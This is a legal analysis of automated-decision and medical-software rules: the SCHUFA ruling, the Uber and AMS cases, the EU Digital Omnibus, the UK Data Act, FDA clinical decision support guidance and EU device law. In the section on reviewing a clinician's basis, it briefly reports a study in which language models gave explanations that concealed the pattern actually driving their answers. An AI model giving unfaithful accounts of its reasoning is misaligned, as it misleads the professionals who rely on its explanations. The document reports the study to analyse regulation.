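Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score. If its staff would have refused 90 of them anyway, because of low income or a history of missed payments, the score changed seven outcomes. If they would have refused only 30, it changed 67. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how many outcomes the score changed. The override rate has the same limitation as a measure of automation bias.

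The Court of Justice did not need to examine how heavily the third party relied on the score, because it took that finding from the Wiesbaden court and the question referred to it was based on the assumption that the third party "draws strongly" on the score. National courts do have to examine it. They can ask for a bank's written lending rules, which may contain an automatic threshold, or compare refusals just above and just below a cut-off. A threshold in the written rules is much better evidence of reliance than a percentage.

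A test that required proof of what the bank would have done without the score would be nearly impossible for a rejected applicant to meet, because applicants see neither the bank's rules nor the agency's formula. A court that accepts a consistent pattern of refusals as enough will sometimes find that a bank depended on the score when it had only taken the score into account. The main consequence of that error is that the agency must justify and explain its score.

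The SCHUFA ruling shifts the right to human intervention, at least in part, from the bank to the credit agency. An employee at the agency can correct wrong data or recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, and the right is most useful against a company that can change the outcome. The bank's refusal can also be a solely automated decision, in which case the person can turn to both companies.

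### Drivers, jobseekers and a ten-euro phone contract

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, the court had to judge the quality of human review directly. Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud after its software detected irregularities. Uber said specialist staff had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had believed this in 2021.

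The appeal court considered the human review little more than symbolic, because Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge its staff had or how much weight they gave to the software's findings. Importantly, the court made Uber prove the review, since Uber had the records and a driver has no way of knowing what happened in an office abroad.

The court also applied Article 22 to outputs with smaller consequences than dismissal. Ola gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which influenced how it allocated work. The drivers were entitled to meaningful information about both, and Uber had to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares. Although a single ride matters little, a system that allocates rides all day determines what a driver earns.

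The first prominent test of the SCHUFA reasoning outside credit came from Austria. Its public employment service, the AMS, had developed a program that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and classed them as high, medium or low. The AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middle group. The program lowered the estimate for women and for people over 50, and lowered it further for women with care duties. Advisers could change the classification, and the AMS described the program as an aid to them.

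The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the program in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December, mainly because the advisers made the final decision and had instructions not to accept the result without question. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. It held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it was decisive for how the AMS classified the person, and it sent the case back for further examination.

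This extends the Court of Justice's reasoning to a single organisation that both calculated the figure and used it. The Court had stressed that its case involved three parties, and its argument about the gap in protection does not apply to the AMS, an employment office that had all the information and could explain its own model. The point about reliance still applied. An organisation therefore cannot count on the adviser's formal power to disagree, even when it handles the whole process itself.

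People in Germany have used the ruling to claim compensation. In spring 2025 the regional courts of Bamberg and Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay claimants 1,000 and 3,000 euros for scoring them in breach of Article 22. Both were first-instance judgments, and other German courts have dismissed similar claims. The outcome can depend on whether the claimant can prove that a particular company relied on the score, which is difficult.

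The Court of Justice returned to Article 22 in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had. The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but saying how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests.

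The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment increased the number of companies that owe an explanation, and its 2025 judgment made it harder for those companies to refuse one.

### Scores and summaries for recruiters

The rulings matter to the firm with the job-application tool once the tool scores applicants. SCHUFA calculates scores from data it has collected for its own business, which makes it a controller, the party that determines why and how to process personal data. But a software vendor that scores CVs on an employer's instructions is usually a processor, which acts for the controller. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection.

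If the recruiters draw strongly on the scores, the Austrian reasoning suggests that a decision has already occurred when the program produces them. The employer would need an exception, most likely the one for contracts, and would have to offer rejected applicants human intervention. A vendor that builds its own candidate database and sells ratings to many employers looks much more like SCHUFA and would need its own exception.

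It is harder to say whether a CV summary counts as a decision. Software writes it automatically, and a recruiter who reads nothing else depends on it completely. But SCHUFA's score was a figure that evaluated a person and that banks could compare with a threshold. A summary has no threshold, and if it only restates the CV, it may not evaluate the applicant. A court could still treat it as a decision if it found that leaving out a qualification was a measure that affects the applicant. That would stretch the ruling quite far, though the same gap in protection exists, since the applicant cannot see the summary and the recruiter doesn't know what it omits.

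A tool's scores may come under Article 22 as they become more accurate. Suppose recruiters ignore a tool's mediocre scores half the time but almost never ignore the more accurate scores of a later version. Under the SCHUFA test, the later scores may be decisions even though the earlier ones were not. The tool's classification under the AI Act's filter stays the same because the vendor has not changed its purpose.

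### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed text would instead state that organisations may take such decisions in those same three situations.

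EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes a move away from the general ban. The change matters even if the same three situations are lawful either way, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the SCHUFA judgment relied on there being a prohibition in principle.

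The change to the contract exception is more substantial. Automated decisions would count as necessary for a contract whether or not the decision could be made another way. A bank could automate all its small-loan decisions, for example, even if it had plenty of staff to assess the applications. Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot call automation necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and having an employee decide is often such a method. Without that test, it is unclear how much the word "necessary" would still exclude.

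The member states' governments have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. In April the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, explained the next version in a note to the other governments (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). At the request of several governments, the presidency kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. But it also added to the preamble that a solely automated decision should be able to count as necessary for a contract even if the decision could also be made with human involvement.

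The Council rejected the form the Commission proposed but kept much of its effect on contracts. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article does, so a court has somewhat more room to ask whether a person should have decided. The presidency's June text left the article and the accompanying passage of the preamble unchanged, according to the explanatory table in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

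The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) cites a report that the last revision of the GDPR part added a Commission review of burdens on small companies, so the compromise on Article 22 probably survived. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. Parliament has more than a thousand amendments to deal with, and negotiations cannot start until it has finished.

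The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU institutions, responded to the package in a joint opinion. The presidency says it took this opinion into account in its April text. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that the authorities opposed a narrower definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed that information would not count as personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person.

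That dispute also affects scoring, because Article 22 applies only to the processing of personal data. Under such a definition, a company that scored coded records without being able to tell whose they were might argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. The customer would hold the key, match the score to a name and reject the applicant. The applicant would again be left without an explanation, because the scoring company would not owe one and the customer could not give one.

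The Council left the definition unchanged, but its June text added an article on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. Under that article, pseudonymisation may be effective enough that people are no longer identifiable to others. How much anonymous scoring this allows will depend on how the authorities and courts apply it. A full CV is difficult to disguise, but a table of incomes and payment histories is easier.

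Neither the Commission nor the Council would redefine "decision" or "solely", so the SCHUFA test would still determine which scores fall under Article 22. The wider contract exception would make more of those scores lawful.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, and has now loosened the rule on automated decisions further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now rely on most of the ordinary lawful grounds to take solely automated decisions with significant effects. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the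 outcome.

The Act also puts into statute what the EU's authorities had left to guidelines. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. If the recruiter follows a ranking, that therefore counts as evidence that the recruiter's involvement was not meaningful. This test is close to asking whether a customer draws strongly on a score.

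The statute does not say what a reviewer must do. In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input and take other factors into account. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The office warned that automation bias and systems too opaque to interpret can make review meaningless, and advised organisations to monitor how often and why their staff accept or reject the output.

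The Act also lets ministers alter the test by specifying in regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that there is or is not meaningful human involvement in certain kinds of case. A minister could declare that a recruiter who sees only a summary has not been meaningfully involved, or that a brief check of a score is enough. The boundary could move in either direction without a new Act or any change in how people work.

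It is uncertain whether a British court would treat the supplier of a score as SCHUFA was treated. British courts may take account of Court of Justice judgments given since the end of 2020 but need not follow them, and the Act refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision", which suggests that the lender takes the decision. The answer matters less than in the EU, because a British credit agency whose score counted as a decision would usually have to give people the safeguards, whereas a German agency in the same position must find an exception before it may calculate the score at all.

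## Software that supports clinicians in United States law

A doctor may read a program's recommendation before prescribing, much as a loan officer reads a credit score. Under American medical device law, the recommendation's legal status depends on how the program's maker intends the doctor to use it, whereas the score's status under the GDPR depends on how the loan officer actually uses it.

### What makes software a device

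Software can be a medical device without any hardware. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that AI counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Makers often need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device.

Taken literally, that definition would cover a program that warns a doctor about two drugs that interact. In December 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition through the Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists four criteria from the statute, all of which must be met. The maker must intend the software:

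1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies;
3. to support a health professional, or give one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

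Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for the exclusion. The exclusion applies to each function separately, so a vendor can sell an exempt reminder and a regulated image reader in one package. Under the European Commission's stricter draft, an exempt component can lose its exemption when it feeds a high-risk one. After notice and a comment period, the US health secretary can bring a function back under regulation on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

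### What the software may read

The criteria on images and medical information concern the software's input data. The FDA treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. An exempt program may use a doctor's written note that a heart recording shows an irregular rhythm, but it may not analyse the recording itself.

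This boundary is fairly easy to apply, and it holds up well as models improve, because improving a model does not change whether its input is a written note or a scan. But a vendor can cross it by replacing a text-only model with one that accepts pictures and inviting doctors to upload photographs of skin lesions, since the new function analyses medical images.

Software that analyzes the written record can recommend a diagnosis and a drug and still be exempt, while software that only measures a shape on a scan is a device. The exemption therefore depends little on how much the software influences the clinician.

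The FDA has also relaxed its view of what counts as medical information. In 2022 the term meant the kind of information professionals normally exchange in a clinical conversation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's commentary, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unclear what that covered. Under the 2026 guidance, other information can qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care.

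### From a list of options to a single recommendation

The FDA has had trouble deciding when software supports a professional and when it directs one. Its 2019 draft guidance distinguished software that "drives" a patient's care from software that only "informs" it, but the FDA dropped that distinction in its final guidance of September 2022, as Ropes & Gray noted in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022).

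The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) used a more mechanical test. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or course of treatment failed the criterion, because the FDA considered it to direct the professional and replace their judgement. Software that listed options could pass, even if it ranked them. Software that supported urgent decisions also failed, and the FDA treated any risk score for a particular disease as a specific output.

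In January 2026 the FDA kept the rule that a specific output fails the criterion, but said it intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA also deleted its statement on risk scores and now tolerates some of them, such as a score for future cardiovascular events based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

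Some of these examples fit the condition poorly. A risk score isn't an option, so it is hard to see how it could be the only appropriate one. Another tolerated program assigns patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon, and two competent doctors may well disagree about that choice.

Software that gives a single recommendation remains a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements against its maker. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe such software as potentially "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not read the statutory criterion more broadly instead. They note that developers get the same result, while the FDA can still withdraw its tolerance. Congress has not changed the statute, so the wider exemption depends on a policy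 that does not bind the agency.

The current FDA guidance is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The FDA calls the change a minor correction, which deleted a reference to time-critical decisions on pages 13 and 14. Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed on 8 January that one such reference remained under the criterion on recommendations, presumably the one the FDA removed. The policy on single recommendations did not change.

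Urgent uses did not become exempt either. The FDA now assesses them mainly under the criterion on independent review, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. It tolerates the cardiovascular score described above and an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not a version of the cardiovascular score that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The examples do not show how a developer should classify a prediction for the next week.

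### A diagnostic program in three steps

Suppose a clinic uses a program that reads written notes and single laboratory results. A patient has been tired for months, and blood tests point clearly to an underactive thyroid. The first version lists possible diagnoses, including thyroid disease, anaemia and depression. The second names only thyroid disease. The third also drafts a prescription for thyroid hormone, which the doctor can sign.

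Nothing here is urgent, and the program uses no images or signals. We assume for now that the doctor can review the basis of the program's output.

| What the program does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| Names one diagnosis | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce if the alternatives are highly improbable |
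| Drafts the order | Device | Device, but the FDA probably does not enforce if the treatment is the only appropriate one and the doctor finalises the order |

Under both versions, the program becomes a device when it names a single diagnosis. In 2022 the maker then had to meet the device requirements, but now it may not have to. Under the 2022 guidance, even the list could have made the program a device if it included a probability for each disease.

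The FDA's tolerance depends on the patient as well as the program. If another tired patient has normal thyroid results, several diagnoses remain plausible, and a program that still names only one falls outside the policy. The FDA's example is a program that may present several diagnoses or just one, depending on the clinical context. The vendor therefore has to build software that can recognize when more than one diagnosis is plausible.

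The FDA's examples don't include a drafted order. The closest is a program that writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, possibly including medication, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. A drafted prescription is similar but may need only a click to approve, whereas someone still has to turn a plan into an order. If the program sent the order itself, no professional would review it, and the FDA's reasons for tolerating the program would no longer apply.

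### Can a clinician review the basis?

The exclusion is based on the assumption that a professional can check the basis for the software's output and use their own judgement to decide. To make this possible, the FDA recommends that developers identify the input data, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and tell the user when information about the patient is missing. Developers may use another method that achieves the same thing.

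The FDA's examples of software that does not qualify for the exemption show that the standard is fairly demanding. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor cannot see which details of the record it used or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another program ranks treatments for depression and fails to qualify partly because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

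In 2026 the FDA made the criterion somewhat easier to meet. A summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, can now be enough, and developers should avoid overloading the professional with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but it also gives doctors less to check.

A language model can easily appear to satisfy the criterion because it can give reasons for any answer, but those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations gave other reasons without mentioning the pattern.

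How much this matters depends on what "basis" means. If it means the evidence for a recommendation, a doctor can check that without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. The doctor can find the thyroid results in the record and read the guideline if the program links to it. If "basis" means what led the software to its output, the model's own explanation may be no help. The FDA appears to want both, since it asks for sources the professional can consult and also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

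Even on the easier reading, a true explanation can leave something out. Suppose the thyroid patient also has low sodium, which can be a sign of adrenal failure. Thyroid hormone can be dangerous for a patient with adrenal failure until a doctor has treated it. If the program cites the thyroid results and the right guideline but omits the sodium, the doctor can verify every stated reason and still sign a harmful order. To notice the omission, the doctor has to read the record, which the program was supposed to spare them.

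The FDA says that a recommendation should not rest on inputs that omit material information. A developer can test for such omissions across many patients, but a doctor with one patient usually cannot. Digital Health Insights explains that a language model can also produce different results from the same prompt. In August 2026 the FDA cited two studies that describe generative AI as too "opaque" to evaluate effectively under the current device rules, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Those studies concern how regulators should evaluate devices, but a doctor has far fewer means of testing a model than a regulator.

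Time is the other weak point. The FDA judges urgency by the clinical task, but a full schedule can leave a doctor as little time as an emergency does. If a doctor sees 25 patients a day and spends four minutes per patient checking the basis of a recommendation, the checks would take 100 minutes a day. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training".

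The agency says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. This is about the only way evidence about real users could affect a product's status, which otherwise depends on what the maker intends. If doctors stop checking a program because it is nearly always right, they come to rely primarily on it, but the maker's intention may not have changed.

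### Automation bias in the guidance

The FDA warns that automation bias may lead a professional to follow incorrect advice from the software, or to fail to act because it gave no prompt. The agency adds that urgency increases the bias because users have no time to consider other information.

In 2022 the FDA said that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list, because the user is then more likely to accept the answer without considering other information. This was its main reason for requiring several options. The 2026 guidance omits that passage and discusses automation bias only in connection with independent review.

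Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 conference paper, written before smartphones were common, to support its concern, and notes that doctors routinely make urgent decisions. The paper is weak support, but the FDA also cites no newer evidence that a single recommendation is safe, and there are now trials in which clinicians received wrong AI advice.

### The arguments over loosening

The main complaint about the 2022 guidance was that it made software worse. Covington, in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), reports criticism that developers had to add artificial choices to their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option. In the thyroid case, a program would have had to list treatments that no competent doctor would consider. Listing them wastes the doctor's attention and may make a weak alternative look reasonable.

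Developers could also easily satisfy the list requirement without giving doctors much of a choice. Since the FDA accepted ranked lists, a developer could put its preferred answer first and two implausible ones below it, and a busy doctor might treat that list much like a single recommendation. This is a good argument against counting options, but it also suggests that some exempt lists may influence doctors more than the FDA assumed.

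Other critics focus on the burden of regulation and what Congress intended. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, warned that FDA policy could hinder the integration of AI tools into patients' records, where the tools could combine several streams of data. Ropes & Gray considered part of the FDA's 2022 reading narrower than Congress had intended. OncoDaily's *What the FDA's New Guidance Signals* quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying when he announced the changes that "the government doesn't need to be regulating everything".

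Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA had been too conservative about low-risk software. But they ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses may harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also find it unusual that the agency made such changes without seeking public comment.

The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is meant to limit this risk, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should establish that the condition is met. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* sensibly interprets the guidance to mean that the FDA still expects a complete list of appropriate options but accepts that some lists have one item. A program that shows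 only one option when others are appropriate gets no protection.

Even so, a program can establish that only one diagnosis is plausible only by ruling out the alternatives, which is much of the work of diagnosis. If it wrongly rules out adrenal disease, it will present thyroid disease as the only possibility and appear to meet the condition. The policy would not cover that case, but neither the doctor nor the vendor would know until someone found the mistake. The condition therefore works best for software that applies a settled guideline to a few recorded facts, and it gives much weaker protection when a language model selects which diagnoses to consider.

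### Generative AI since January 2026

The guidance applies to software regardless of the technology it uses, but general-purpose AI products are hard to classify under it. Hardian Health says the status of OpenEvidence, a product that answers medical questions, remains unclear. A doctor can ask such a product about a guideline, or describe a particular patient and get a single diagnosis. Researchers have found that language models readily give the kind of answers a medical device would give.

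On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its page about the paper, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It suggests assessing risk by how independently a function acts and how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, describes a scale that runs from giving information to directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. On that scale, the thyroid program's list would be information, and the drafted prescription would come close to supervised action. The scale is more like the 2019 distinction between informing and driving care than a count of options. The FDA would also judge how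 directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.

The FDA is considering tests for generative AI devices, loosely modelled on how medicine assesses practitioners. According to Innolitics, developers might have to check whether a model shows false confidence, drifts beyond its intended scope in a long conversation or encourages automation bias. These tests could reveal much that a doctor cannot see when reviewing one recommendation. However, the FDA proposes them for devices, so they would not apply to a program that qualifies for the exclusion.

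The paper does not settle which programs those are. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical gap and says formal policy could take months or years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software functions that fall outside the statutory definition. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

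*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to bear more of the responsibility, arguing that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument concerns regulated devices, but it applies more strongly to exempt software, where the professional's own review replaces the FDA's.

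## Software that informs treatment in European and British law

In the United States, a program that checks prescriptions against patients' records can fall outside device law if the doctor can review the basis for its warnings. In the EU, the same program is a medical device because it informs a decision about treatment, even if the doctor can easily check its warnings. EU device law does not cover software that only stores or transmits data or runs simple searches.

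### The French prescribing software

The leading case began with a French decree of November 2014, which required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Certifiers would check, among other things, that the software showed prices, let doctors prescribe by generic name and carried no advertising. Snitem, a trade association of device companies, and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the rules. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device with a CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and that member states may not create further obstacles for such devices. Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017) identifies the Philips product as Intellispace Critical Care and Anesthesia, which gives information to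 doctors in anaesthesia and intensive care.

The Conseil d'État asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such software could be a device even though it does not itself act in or on the human body. The directive then in force defined a device partly by how it achieves its "principal intended action in or on the human body". Software that only shows the doctor a warning does not act on the patient's body, so one could argue that it falls outside the definition.

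The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, rejected that argument. The phrase rules out products that work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, but it does not require a device to act directly on the body. The EU legislature had added stand-alone software to the definition in 2007, and requiring direct action would have excluded much of the software it meant to include. Whether software qualifies depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Software that compares a patient's data with the drugs the doctor is considering, to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, has a medical purpose. Once such software had its CE marking, France could not demand another certificate for that function.

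Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe this as the Court's first decision on stand-alone software as a medical device. Under the decision, a program that displays the contraindications from a drug's official instructions is not a device, and neither is one that only gives the name of the generic equivalent. If the instructions warn against use in severe asthma, a program can show that warning to every doctor without becoming a device. It becomes one when it identifies that a particular patient has severe asthma, even if it displays the same warning, because it is then doing the matching that the doctor would otherwise do.

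### From simple search to Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced the directive in May 2021. National authorities interpret it together in the Medical Device Coordination Group, which the European Commission chairs. The group published its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which does not bind courts, and published a revision on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025).

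The group separates whether software is a device from how strictly to regulate it, and risk plays no part in the first question. A records system that loses allergy data can cause a death, but it is not a device if it has no medical purpose of its own. To be a device, software must generally do more to data than store, archive, communicate, simply search or losslessly compress it, and it must do so for a medical purpose and for the benefit of individual patients.

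"Simple search" originally meant retrieving records by matching their metadata, as a library catalogue does. A May 2025 working draft of the Medical Device Coordination Group's revised *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) narrowed the exclusion for simple search as the tools improved. Under the draft, a search that contributes to a medical purpose, such as one using natural language processing, is no longer simple. The European Commission was more lenient toward natural-language search in court databases in its AI Act draft.

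Risk then determines the class, from I (low) through IIa and IIb to III (high). For software the main provision is Rule 11 of the Regulation:

- Software that provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if such decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
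- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if changes in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other device software is in class I.

Before software in class IIa or higher can be sold, a notified body must take part in its assessment. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments designate to assess products. Manufacturers assess class I software themselves.

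Very little medical software falls in Class I, because nearly all of it provides information for some decision. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the present wording leaves virtually no device software in the class. The Coordination Group's examples of Class I software are an app that calculates fertile days for couples trying to conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people with difficulty speaking.

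The group offers a grid, based on international guidance, for choosing among the higher classes. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output to the decision.

| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
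| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The Medical Device Coordination Group puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images in class III. It puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for a patient with a particular genetic mutation in the lower class IIa, because that software informs the oncologist. American law might exempt the ranking software altogether. In the EU, the oncologist's role lowers the software's class but cannot exempt it from regulation.

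### A hospital records system gains two functions

A hospital records system that only stores prescriptions and laboratory results replaces a paper file and is not a device. The Coordination Group takes the same view even of systems that store vital signs in intensive care.

The vendor then adds a feature that reads the latest kidney test when a doctor prescribes gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, and warns if the dose looks too high. After Snitem, this is clearly a device, but its class is less clear. Too much gentamicin can cause permanent deafness, an irreversible deterioration in health, so the warning could belong in class III on a literal reading of Rule 11. The Coordination Group asks whether a decision based on wrong information is reasonably likely to have such an effect. If the condition is serious but not critical, and the warning only informs or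 drives the doctor's choice, it falls in class IIa on the grid.

In the next version, the system also proposes a lower dose. This function counts as a device too, but the vendor must now decide whether it drives treatment, and so stays in class IIa, or treats the patient, and so moves to class IIb. The vendor has a financial reason to choose class IIa. A notified body examines the product in either case, so someone other than the vendor reviews that choice.

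The storage function remains outside device law. The Court of Justice held in Snitem that only the modules that meet the definition need a CE marking, and that the manufacturer must identify where they begin and end. Under the 2025 draft, however, the manufacturer must also assess how a non-medical function affects safety if the medical function needs it. In this example, the warning is useless if the records system delivers yesterday's kidney result, so the vendor must show that the data arrive correctly and on time. Osborne Clarke's *New MDCG guidelines put online stores and software developers on the medtech* (2025) confirms that the published revision expanded its guidance on modular software.

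Device law does not regulate the records system, but it makes the vendor responsible for that system where the warning depends on it. This puts it between the American function-by-function approach and the Commission's stricter AI Act draft.

Software that issues the warning or proposes the dose is already a device, so a better model would not change its status. Because EU device law has such a low threshold, there is less room for tools to lose an exemption by improving than under the American exclusion. The doubtful cases are at the bottom of the scale, among search, transcription and summary tools.

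### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the device rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that some requirements are out of proportion to the risks and lead manufacturers, especially small ones, to withdraw or delay products. It estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate.

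The new Rule 11 would reverse the current default by placing software with a clinical benefit in class I unless an exception put it higher. The exceptions largely write the Coordination Group's grid into law, including the distinction between informing and driving clinical management. Software for critical or serious conditions would therefore stay in roughly the same class as it has under the grid now.

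Any real change would concern non-serious conditions, where the drafting is poor. One exception assigns to class IIa any output intended for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation". Read literally, this covers all software for minor conditions and would keep class I almost empty. If the drafters meant only software that treats or diagnoses, as the grid suggests, a program that informs a doctor's choice of hay fever tablet would drop from class IIa to class I.

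Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change the classification of software. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* expects that significantly more software could move to class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the classification changes modest and expects almost all device software to stay in class IIa or above. Both readings are reasonable, which is a good reason to rewrite the sentence before adoption.

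Support for simplification in general is broad. The European Parliament asked for a revision in October 2024, and a month later nine governments, including those of France and Germany, set out reforms they considered necessary. The Commission received 427 valid submissions in autumn 2025. Companies sent almost half of them and consumer organisations sent one, so they are weak evidence of what patients would accept. They also predate the new wording of Rule 11.

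COCIR, a European trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, supports the aim but objects to the wording. It considers "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" too open to interpretation. It would drop the distinction between informing and driving and make oversight by a health professional a factor in a device's class. The objection has some precedent, since the FDA dropped the same distinction in 2022. The remedy is more doubtful, because it would bring the American reliance on the professional's review into European law, and a manufacturer can write "for use under professional oversight" in a manual without knowing how closely anyone will check the software's output.

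Public records suggest that the proposal had not been adopted by early December, so the present Rule 11 still applies. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, listed the proposal in March as legislation in progress. *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026), published the same day, forecast adoption by the summer.

### How the device class decides the AI Act's duties

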